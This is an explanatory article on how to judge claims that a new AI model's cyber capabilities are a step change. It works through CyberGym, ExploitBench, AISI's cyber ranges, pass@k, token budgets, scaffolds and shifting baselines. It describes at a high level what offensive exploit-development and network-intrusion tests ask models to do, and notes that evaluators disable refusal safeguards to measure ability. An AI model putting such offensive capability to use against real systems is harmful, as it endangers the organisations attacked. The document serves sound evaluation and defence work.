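# How to Judge Whether a New AI Model's Cyber Capabilities Are a Step Change

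## What do cyber tests measure, and what would count as a step change?

Developers of large AI models test new ones for skill in computer security. In a typical test, the model attempts a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer or making a faulty program crash. The company then publishes the share it completed, often beside the figure for an earlier model. Governments and security teams watch these figures because a model that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders. A large rise from one model to the next can mean that attackers will soon be able to do something they couldn't do before. It can also mean that the new model was allowed to use more computation, or that the test measures something other than the ability it is named for.

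On 7 April 2026, the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement, said the model "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills", meaning finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before models of similar ability spread. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work. As evidence, Anthropic cited thousands of serious flaws the model had already found, one of them 27 years old, and results on the CyberGym benchmark. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* gives the CyberGym scores as 83.1% for the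 new model and 66.6% for its predecessor.

Sceptics answered that GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, did about as well on a range of cyber tests, and that its launch brought no catastrophe. The research organisation Epoch AI took up the quarrel in June, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), and by the end of the year newer models had raised the same question again. Seven models recur in the evidence:

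- Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026), the company's next-best model when it announced Mythos Preview and so the baseline, or point of comparison, for the April claim.
- Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 7 April 2026), open only to Glasswing participants.
- GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, spring 2026).
- Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 9 June 2026), modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests.
- GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, July 2026), which reached the public a little under two months before its successor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*.
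- GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 3 September 2026), the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level of its own scale of cyber risk, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
- GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), which IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates to 17 November 2026.

### Finding a weakness and using it

Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness that nobody had pointed out, like a guard noticing that a warehouse window doesn't latch. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into working unauthorised access or control, like a burglar working out how to get through that window, past an inner door and into the stockroom.

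Epoch AI explains that discovery in software can mean reading through code for lines that would let someone corrupt the computer's memory. Exploit development then means finding the precise inputs that turn the corruption into something useful to an attacker. The most valuable result is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender can do a lot with discovery alone, because they can fix the flaws they find. A working exploit also helps the defender by proving that a suspected flaw is real, which saves them from chasing false alarms.

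A proof of concept is an input that shows a flaw is there, and it falls between finding the flaw and exploiting it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a 22 May post by Anthropic's researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), stresses that a proof of concept shows only that a bug can be reached or reproduced, not whether anyone could use it to do harm. The post also narrowed the company's claim. Anthropic's April announcement had described a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, while the May post applied the word "step-change" to exploit development, the skill that had most worried the researchers in internal testing.

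### Five kinds of test

The simplest common format is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF. The model must exploit a weakness in a self-contained target to retrieve a hidden string, the flag, which proves that it got in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sorts its CTFs into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI cautioned that even the expert CTFs test particular skills in isolation, whereas a real attack can require dozens of linked steps across many machines.

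Tests of vulnerability reproduction use past flaws in real software. CyberGym includes 1,507 such flaws. The model receives a description of a flaw and must produce an input that crashes the program. The attempt counts only if the same input doesn't crash the repaired version. A high score is poor evidence that a model can discover flaws, because the description already points to the weakness. It is also incomplete evidence of exploit development, because a crash is only a proof of concept.

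Exploit-development tests measure how far a model can get in exploiting a known flaw. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, contains 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model receives the vulnerable version and the repair, and earns credit for each of 16 capabilities it gains, up to running arbitrary code. ExploitGym, led by researchers at several universities, is broader and stricter. It contains 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, allows two hours for each, and gives credit only for running unauthorised code through the intended flaw. But its standard setup switches off the usual security protections, which ExploitBench leaves on. Two tests of the same skill can therefore give the same model very different scores.

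A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" represents a company network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. The score is either the average number of steps completed or the share of attempts that reach the end. AISI designed its early ranges as chains of planted weaknesses, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In December 2026 it published results on its "Zero Energy" range, which has stronger controls and no planted route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that this range still had no human or AI team responding to the intrusion.

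The tests closest to practice are searches for unknown flaws in real software, often called zero-days because the developer has had no days to repair them. Anthropic's April search was one of these, and the security firm Irregular has built a test called FrontierCyber on the same principle. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, models taking this test work towards concrete security objectives on real software and hardware.

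Results from more realistic tests are harder to compare. Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so we can't calculate what share of them a model found, and the number found grows with the money spent on searching. Ranges take experts a long time to build, and few exist. In May, AISI left them out of its trend estimates because it had only two. Only the small artificial exercises are numerous enough to show a trend over several years.

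### What the score depends on

The same model can score quite differently on the same test depending on how the tester runs it, including how many attempts the tester allows. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in four attempts is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

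Comparing pass@1 with the success rate over several attempts helps distinguish a model that is unreliable across tasks from one that almost never solves some of them, which pass@1 alone can't do. In OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, as Engadget reported, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If GPT-5.6 Sol had had the same 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. Its actual result was far lower, so its failures must have clustered on tasks that it almost never solved.

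Pass@k matters more for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but Cheng and colleagues point out that a real exploit may get only one try. The developers' own tests differ in how many attempts they count. In Epoch AI's catalogue, CyberGym uses pass@1, Anthropic's test on financial contracts uses pass@8, and OpenAI's internal cyber ranges use pass@16.

Scores also depend on the token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write on one task (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared the limit. For comparisons over time, AISI allows only 2.5 million. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this low cap understates what the models can do, but uses it to keep old and new results comparable. A score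 of 40% therefore applies only to that budget, and an attacker with more money or time might do better.

The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. ExploitBench's standard comparison runs every model in the same scaffold, whereas ExploitGym lets each model run in the one its developer recommends. Using the same scaffold gives a cleaner comparison between models, while using the recommended one is closer to how people would use them.

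Two tests of the same model may examine different versions of it. Developers save versions, called checkpoints, as they train a model, and these can differ in ability. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and the newer one finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the older one. Testers may also switch off the safeguards that make the public version refuse dangerous requests, as AISI did for Zero Energy. This is reasonable for measuring ability, but the public version may refuse to do what the tested version did.

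### Three meanings of "step change"

People used the term "step change" loosely early in the Mythos debate. In April, SecurityWeek called the model "a step change in performance" over Anthropic's existing models. That described general performance and gave no baseline for cyber capabilities. Writers on the subject tend to conflate at least three separate claims.

One kind of step change is a departure from trend, where the new result is clearly higher than an informed observer would have expected from earlier models' results. Cyber scores were already rising fast before April 2026, so a large gain over the previous model is not strong evidence of a departure by itself. AISI used "step-change" in this sense in May, when it found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both exceeded its earlier estimates. It added that it could not yet tell whether the two results were an isolated break or the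 start of a faster trend. If they were the start of a faster trend, another gain of the same size would be expected.

Another is a new kind of ability, where a model does something its predecessors could not do or did too rarely to be relied on. Cheng and colleagues argue that Mythos Preview builds complete exploits against widely used software, while the best models of February could barely develop exploits even with most defences disabled. Evidence for such a claim has to show that the older models failed under fair conditions, with enough attempts and a large enough budget, and not just that they are missing from the results table.

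The remaining claim is that the model crosses a level at which the risk to other people changes. OpenAI's Critical threshold is meant to mark such a level. *Path to Astra* lists two conditions for it, one of which is the ability to build working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human intervention. Risk also depends on who can use the model, what a run costs and how good the defences are. After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the progress of such models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". In the same post, Help Net Security reports, he warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

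A hypothetical example shows how a model can clearly beat the trend without showing a new ability or posing a greater danger to well-defended targets. A company releases a model every three months, and the first four score 20, 30, 40 and 50% at pass@1 on a fixed set of practice break-ins. The trend predicts 60% for the fifth, but it scores 80%, a level not expected for another six months. However, the fourth model had already solved every one of those tasks at least once when given ten attempts, so the fifth is more reliable at tasks the fourth could already do. The practice targets are also all small, outdated networks of a kind that criminals already break into with free tools. These results therefore don't show an increase in the danger to a well-run bank.

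Now suppose instead that the fifth model scores exactly 60%, but in one of its successes it becomes the first model to take over a network with working defences. Its score is on trend, but it has a new ability. We could not tell from the score alone whether the risk has changed. Gradual progress can also carry a model past a danger level, which is a good reason to reserve "step change" for departures from trend and new abilities, and to assess risk separately.

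### What the two sides were comparing

In the dispute over Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared its model with Opus 4.6 and other earlier models, while the sceptics compared it with GPT-5.5, which was not part of Anthropic's baseline. If a competitor catches up within weeks, the leader's advantage was short, but both models may still be well ahead of everything before them, and AISI's May results suggest they are. Anthropic had predicted in April that such abilities would soon spread.

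The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch is evidence about the model's risk, but it is little evidence of its ability. A capable model may do no visible damage for some time because its safeguards hold or because attackers are slow to adopt it.

Epoch AI raised two further doubts about the claim of parity. Some of the comparisons used the early, weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and several of the tests were close to saturation, meaning that the best models score so near the attainable maximum that the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI assessed Anthropic's claim separately for the two skills and found a large advance in exploit development and an uncertain one in vulnerability discovery. CyberGym, the cyber benchmark Anthropic named in its April announcement, does not fully cover either skill.

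## What does a sixteen-point gain on CyberGym show by itself?

Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. To judge that gap, we need to know what a model has to do to solve a task and how much room the test leaves above 83%.

### How a task works

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds large numbers of random inputs to open-source programs and logs the ones that cause faults. For each flaw, the team could recover the program before and after its repair, along with an input known to trigger the flaw. They kept 1,507 flaws from 188 projects, disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025. Most are memory errors in C or C++ programs, where the program reads or writes memory it shouldn't.

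Each task has four steps:

1. The model receives the unrepaired source code, a working copy of the program and a short description of the flaw, with details such as its type, cause and rough location. The median description is 24 words long, while the median program has about 387,000 lines of code.
2. The model reads the code and writes an input that it expects to trigger the flaw.
3. It submits the input, sees whether the program crashed, and can revise the input and submit again. Built-in checks called sanitizers force a crash when the program misuses memory, so that an otherwise silent error becomes visible.
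4. The testers check that the input crashes the unrepaired version but not the repaired one.

Pass@1 on CyberGym therefore means one run per task, which can include many submissions. In their tests, Wang and colleagues allowed up to 100 rounds of action per run. The comparison in the last step checks whether the crash comes from the described flaw. An input that crashes both versions has probably triggered a different flaw, so it gets no credit.

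Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which security experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. In 2025, the best model in the team's main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 17.9%. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a smaller set of 300 tasks when the team let it reason at length.

### Could the gain be luck?

Anthropic gives CyberGym scores of 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.67 for Opus 4.6 and 0.83 for Mythos Preview in the Mythos Preview system card, the technical report that accompanied the model. The card's chart also puts the older Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.51, according to the online summary *CyberGym*. The blog post *How good is Mythos?* lists GPT-5.5 at 81.8%.

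A model would score a little differently on another 1,507 flaws of the same kind, and it might also do so on a second run at the same ones. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. For a test on which the model either solves a task or doesn't, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For the two scores in the April claim, the arithmetic is:

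- Opus 4.6: √(0.666 × 0.334 / 1,507) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 points.
- Mythos Preview: √(0.831 × 0.169 / 1,507) ≈ 0.010, or 1.0 point.
- The difference between them: √(1.2² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.6 points.

The gain is about ten times its standard error, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 20 points, so sampling noise can't explain it. But the interval applies only to flaws like those in OSS-Fuzz. It doesn't cover mistakes in a web application's login system, for example, because CyberGym contains no flaws of that kind.

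Smaller gaps in the same results could easily be noise. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 1.3 points, with a standard error of 1.4. Opus 4.6 leads Sonnet 4.6 by less than two points, with a standard error of 1.7. These totals don't establish which model in either pair is better at the test.

### Comparing the models task by task

The calculation above treats the two models as if they had taken separate tests, but both attempted the same 1,507 tasks. Miller recommends taking the difference between the models on each task and calculating the standard error of those differences. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels out. If the correlation between the two models' results were 0.5, a value Miller uses as an illustration, the standard error would fall from 1.6 points to 1.1.

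A paired comparison would also show which tasks only one of the two models solved. The scores correspond to about 1,004 solved tasks for Opus 4.6 and 1,252 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview could have reached its total by solving everything Opus 4.6 solved plus another 248 tasks, or by solving all 503 tasks that Opus 4.6 failed and failing 255 that Opus 4.6 solved. The second case is implausible, but Mythos Preview likely failed some tasks that Opus 4.6 solved. In the 2025 tests, the best model solved 17.9% of the tasks, while all the models together solved 27.2%, so weaker models must have solved many tasks that the best one missed. A defender deciding whether to stop using an older model would want to know about such losses.

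Tasks from the same project, however, can make the result look more precise than it is. Ten of the 188 projects supply 37.6% of the tasks, or about 567. A model that handles one project's file format well may solve a dozen of its tasks for that reason alone, and those successes provide less information than successes on a dozen unrelated programs.

Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which accounts for how much results within a group rise and fall together. On one reading-comprehension test it was about three times as large as the simple standard error, and on another it was only 10% larger. Calculating it for CyberGym would require the result on every task. But even if we triple the simple standard error to almost 5 points, the 16.5-point gap is more than three times that size. The true correction may well be smaller, since Wang and colleagues note that the big projects contain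 many separate components. Their conclusions about the early models also held when they resampled the tasks to balance the projects.

### The same gain on four scales

A writer can make a rise from 66.6% to 83.1% look modest or dramatic by choosing among several correct figures. The gain is 16.5 percentage points, or about 25% in relative terms. The failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. The odds, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, rose from 2.0 to 4.9, a factor of about 2.5.

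Percentage points are useful for estimating how much more work the new model will finish. A security team with 100 similar bug reports to reproduce could expect 16 or 17 more successes. The relative rise is more useful for estimating cost. If an attempt costs the same with both models, 25% more successes make each success a fifth cheaper. The failure rate matters most when a person has to handle whatever the model can't do, because that person would have about half as much left to do.

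Odds are better than percentage points for comparing gains that start from different levels. As a score nears 100%, fewer failures remain, and they tend to be on the hardest tasks. A rise of 16.5 points from 50% roughly doubles the odds of success. The same rise from 83.1%, to 99.6%, would multiply them by about 50.

Opus 4.6 scored about 16 points more than Opus 4.5 on CyberGym, and Mythos Preview later made almost the same gain over Opus 4.6. But the first gain multiplied the odds of success by 1.9 and cut failures by about a third, while the second multiplied the odds by 2.5 and cut failures by half. The later gain was therefore larger on both of these scales.

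Odds can also mislead when the tasks don't range smoothly from easy to hard. If several hundred tasks share one obstacle, a small improvement that overcomes it will produce a big jump on any of these scales. Long inputs may be one such obstacle. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found that the two models they examined solved only about 10% of the tasks whose known triggering input was longer than 100 bytes. Such tasks make up 65.7% of the test. To reach 83.1%, Mythos Preview must have solved at least 74% of them, even if it solved every other task. By the same arithmetic, Opus 4.6 had already solved at least 49%, so much of the progress on long inputs came before Mythos Preview.

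### The baseline moved

About a week after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In a footnote to the Opus 4.7 announcement, Anthropic raised Opus 4.6's CyberGym score from 66.6% to 73.8%, explaining that it had "updated our harness parameters to better elicit cyber capability". The same model had scored higher with different scaffold settings.

The correction is worth 7.2 points, more than 40% of the original gap, and is itself too large to put down to chance. Epoch AI adopted the new figure, rounded to 74%, for its Cyber-ECI, an index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one score per model. The size of Mythos Preview's gain depends heavily on which baseline we use:

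| Measure of the gain | Opus 4.6 at 66.6% | Opus 4.6 at 73.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 16.5 | 9.3 |
| Standard error, in points | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Relative rise | 25% | 13% |
| Cut in failures | 49% | 35% |
| Odds multiplied by | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The smaller gap is still about six times its standard error, but it is more vulnerable to clustering among related tasks. If clustering tripled the standard error, the 95% interval would run from less than 1 point to about 18.

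Anthropic did not specify in the footnote which settings produced Mythos Preview's 83.1%. If it used the updated settings, the like-for-like gap is 9.3 points. If it used the old ones, the original 16.5 points is the fair comparison, and the 9.3-point gap compares an older model on the updated settings with a newer one that might also have gained from them. Later figures don't settle the question. Anthropic still lists Sonnet 4.6 at 65.2% in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, in line with the April figure, so it may not have rerun every older model. It is therefore safer to quote both gaps and explain why they differ.

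### How high can a score go?

The figures for failures and odds assume that a perfect model would score 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks have descriptions too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the maximum. This fits with what Wang and colleagues found when they built the test. They used an AI model to filter out uninformative descriptions, then reviewed 300 cases by hand and found the filter 96% precise.

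A lower maximum score doesn't affect the gap in points, but it raises the share of the possible improvement that Mythos Preview achieved. If we use the revised baseline and assume a maximum of 95%, Opus 4.6 fell 21.2 points short and Mythos Preview fell 11.9 points short, so the newer model removed 44% of the avoidable failures. That share would be 57% with a maximum of 90%, and 83% with a maximum of 85%. When scores are this close to the maximum, a small error in estimating it changes the result a lot.

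Epoch AI suspects that a 5% allowance for faulty tasks is too low, and considers CyberGym essentially saturated. One reason is that the prompt doesn't make it very clear that only the described flaw counts, so a model might trigger an easier flaw in the same program and stop. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 card gives some support to this suspicion. It reports how often each of three models caused any crash and how often each reproduced the described flaw. The last column below divides the second figure by the first.

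| Model | Any crash | Described flaw | Share of crashed tasks that hit the described flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.4% | 52.7% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.3% | 65.2% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 78.1% | 82% |

Opus 4.8 caused a crash on nearly every task, but its crashes were no more likely than Sonnet 4.6's to come from the flaw the task described. A model that crashed every program and hit the described flaw at the same rate would score about 82%. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, so both may have been close to a limit set by how the test presents its tasks. Three models from one developer are weak evidence for such a limit. The described flaw may also have been harder to trigger than the other flaws in the remaining tasks, in which case the test could still separate better models from worse ones.

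CyberGym counts some valuable crashes as failures. Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs that had crashed a repaired program, and 35 of them still crashed the latest version. The team identified nine previously unreported flaws from those 35.

The disputed maximum score affects the comparison with GPT-5.5. *How good is Mythos?* describes CyberGym as a good, unsaturated benchmark and treats its scores as the strongest evidence against a large jump in ability. That argument depends on models having room to score above 83%. If both models are near the attainable maximum, a near-tie is weak evidence that they are equally capable. In its system card, Anthropic preferred CyberGym to CTFs as a measure of ability. But its Frontier Red Team, which studies cyber risks, wrote in a post that Mythos "mostly saturates" the benchmarks Anthropic had used to track these skills, so the team had turned to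 searching real software.

### From reproducing flaws to finding them

Wang and colleagues argue, with some evidence, that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the latest versions of 431 open-source projects without any description of a flaw. GPT-5, which had the better CyberGym score when it could reason at length, found 22 previously unknown flaws, while GPT-4.1 found 7. This is a reason to trust the order of CyberGym scores, but two models are too few to show how many more flaws a model will find for each point it gains.

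GPT-4.1 reproduced the target flaw in about 9% of tasks with a description of it and 3.5% without one. Comparing Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 without descriptions would therefore be better evidence of how well they find flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a later and broader test from an overlapping team, uses 920 flaws from 139 projects to test whether a model can find a flaw, demonstrate it with an input and write a repair.

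The April result shows that Mythos Preview, as Anthropic tested it, reproduced known memory flaws more often than Opus 4.6. It is poor evidence of a new ability, because Opus 4.6 could already do this for at least two-thirds of the tasks. The additional successes may include some flaws that Opus 4.6 could never trigger and others that it would have triggered on a second or third attempt. The obvious way to tell these apart would be to run Opus 4.6 repeatedly on the tasks it failed.

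## Was the earlier model tested under the same conditions?

You can attribute a difference between two scores to the models only if the tests were alike in every other way that matters. On CyberGym, for example, new scaffold settings alone raised Opus 4.6's score by 7.2 points. The table lists eight conditions to check and gives an example of how each could distort the new model's apparent gain over the old one. If the two models' conditions were swapped, the distortion would go in the opposite direction.

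| Condition | Example of a mismatch | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | The old model had a lower cap | Too large |
| Time limit | Both models had two hours, but the new model's provider responded more slowly | Too small |
| Attempts | The new model's best result comes from ten runs, the old model's from five | Too large |
| Scaffold | The tester improved the scaffold between the two tests | Too large |
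| Tools | Only the new model could browse the web | Too large |
| Safeguards | The old model refused some tasks, while the new one ran without safeguards | Too large |
| Task subset | The tester dropped some faulty tasks before testing the new model | Too large |
| Who ran the test | A developer tuned the set-up for its new model and copied a rival's score from elsewhere | Too large |

Most of these examples favour the new model because testers tend to improve their set-ups over time and rarely retest old models.

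### Time, attempts and tools

Two models given the same time limit can do very different amounts of work. *ExploitBench* (2026) notes that models differed about eightfold in how many turns they took under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, where a turn is one action by the model and the result it sees. Some of that spread may come from how fast each provider's servers were responding that day. ExploitBench instead caps turns at 300, but this favours models that do more in each turn.

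Extra runs make a model's average score more precise without pushing it up or down, but they tend to raise its best score. A model with a 10% chance of completing a cyber range on each run has a 41% chance of completing it at least once in five runs, and a 65% chance in ten. The claim that a new model is the first to complete a range is therefore weaker if earlier models had fewer attempts.

Tools often come with the scaffold, so a tester who changes the scaffold may also change the tools. For CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, Epoch AI uses only the OpenAI results in which the models could browse the web, so all the models it compares had that tool.

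### How much the scaffold matters

Evidence from coding tests is mixed on how much the scaffold affects a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a much smaller effect when it ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task. But one model used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, a difference that could affect its score if the token cap were tight.

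The effect also varies by test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models ranked across different scaffolds, with higher values meaning more consistent rankings. Values ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, though with wide uncertainty at both ends. The paper recommends testing the same models in several scaffolds if the aim is to compare the models themselves.

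There is less evidence for cyber tests. *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, by the security vendor depthfirst, reports a success rate of about 53% on CyberGym for the company's agent system, compared with about 28% in earlier evaluations. This is a vendor's claim about its own system, but the reported rise of about 25 points is larger than the 16.5-point difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

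A scaffold can also determine whether a model succeeds at all, which matters for claims of a new ability. Cheng and colleagues report that only one model other than Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. It did so on 2 of the 41 flaws, and only in a proprietary scaffold.

### Safeguards, task lists and testers

Anthropic's June models show how much safeguards can affect a score. Claude Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 in its safeguards, which include classifiers that detect cyber requests. When they detect one, the older Opus 4.8 takes over. As a result, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks in Anthropic's tests, while Mythos 5 scored much higher. In another internal evaluation, Anthropic set Fable 5 to block such requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and the model made no progress, according to The Hacker News (2026). Comparing an old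 model with safeguards to a new one without them would mix the gain in ability with the effect of the safeguards.

Changing the task list can change a model's score even if its abilities stay the same. CVE-Bench has 40 target applications, but OpenAI uses only 34. A model that breaks into 17 of those scores 50% on OpenAI's version, but would score 42.5% on the full test if it failed on the other six. OpenAI also rebuilt its CTF test set-up between o3 and GPT-5, and Epoch AI treats the results before and after the change as coming from two separate tests.

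A developer knows how to get the most out of its own model and has less reason to try hard with a competitor's. On ExploitBench, Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified the results. It also ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, though *ExploitGym* (2026) states that the academic authors designed the test and its method. Having one team run both Claude models makes the comparison between them fairer, but comparisons with other companies' models may still be unfair.

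### How far a larger token budget raises scores

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how scores change with the amount of computation a model uses on a task. They gave each model a large token budget and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded, so they could calculate the score at every smaller budget from the same runs. Suppose a model attempts a task five times, succeeds after 1 million, 4 million and 30 million tokens, and fails twice. Its score is 20% at a budget of 2 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million.

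The main experiment covered six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests outside security. For cyber tasks, the team reused AISI's results for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, including the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Each model attempted 71 CTF tasks five times, using up to 50 million tokens per attempt. When a conversation grew too long for the model to process at once, the earlier parts were replaced with a summary.

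Outside security, the gains over typical published budgets varied widely:

- On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points.
- On two coding tests that already allowed large budgets, roughly 1.4 and 1.9 times as many tokens added only 1.3 and 0.3 points.
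- On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points.

On the CTF tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, though a rise of about 0.3 points between 25 and 50 million tokens was enough to count as improving. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve another 8% or so of the tasks, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the budget that cyber evaluations typically allow.

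A larger token budget doesn't help a model that is stuck. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget on Cybench, another set of CTF tasks. A low score is better evidence that a model can't do the tasks if the score stays flat as the budget grows than if it is still rising.

### Why newer models gain more

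AISI found that until late 2025, many models stopped improving early in a long attempt. They lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over many steps, so extra tokens mostly added cost. Newer models are less prone to these failures and can keep making progress for longer.

Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model used to solve it. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task takes millions. A low token cap therefore rules out the longest tasks first. This lowers a newer model's score more, because an older model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. If both models have the same low cap, the gap between them looks smaller than it would at a high one. No model finished the cyber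 range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so with a cap of 10 million, none would have completed it.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the models' release dates with how steeply their CTF scores rose as the budget grew. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean the order of release matched the order of steepness exactly.

Newer models were also more efficient on tasks that older models could solve, which helps them at low budgets. All ten models solved the same 27 of the 71 tasks in at least two of their five attempts. The study's statistical model implies that the newest model needed only about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest on these tasks. The gap still widened as budgets grew, because the newer models also solved harder tasks. On a test where the new model already solves almost every task, a larger budget could instead help the older model catch up, because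 the new model has little left to gain.

When only the old model had a low token cap, the gain looks too large instead. In AISI's first chart of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had about ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, so they can be compared fairly. Opus 4.5 had only five runs at that length, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never went beyond 10 million tokens. We can't tell from its result alone how far Sonnet 3.7 would have got with ten times as many. GPT-4o had the same 10-million cap, but Epoch AI kept GPT-4o's score because the model had stopped making progress well before the limit.

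Published scores often come without the information needed to check this. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported results on the tests in their study. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 47 gave no time limit and 34 didn't give the number of runs per task. The team recommends comparing generations of models at the same budgets, over a wide range, and publishing the whole curve of scores against budget.

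### Equal tokens or equal money

Two models with the same token budget can cost very different amounts to run. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview costs four to five times as much per token as GPT-5.5. It finds the two models about level at equal tokens and suggests that GPT-5.5 might be well ahead at equal cost.

AISI illustrates the effect of token budgets with a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If GPT-5.5 were run on the same amount of money as Mythos Preview, it would get four to five times as many tokens, which is 2 to 2.3 doublings. At that rate, its score would rise by 11 to 12.5 points. This is a rough estimate because AISI's example is only an illustration, and the gain would be much smaller on a test where GPT-5.5's score had already levelled off.

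Comparing models at the same number of tokens shows which one does more with the same amount of reading and writing. This is the better way to track ability over time, because a developer can halve its prices without changing the model. Comparing them at the same dollar cost shows which would be more useful to an attacker or a security team with, say, $10,000 to spend.

Test designers disagree about whether to give models the same spending cap. ExploitBench avoids one because it would penalise models with expensive tokens. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting work, uses spending caps because companies price tokens differently and also divide text into tokens differently. It ran the same tasks at caps from $1 to $50. Raising the cap helped expensive models such as Claude Fable 5 the most, because the lower caps paid for very few of their tokens.

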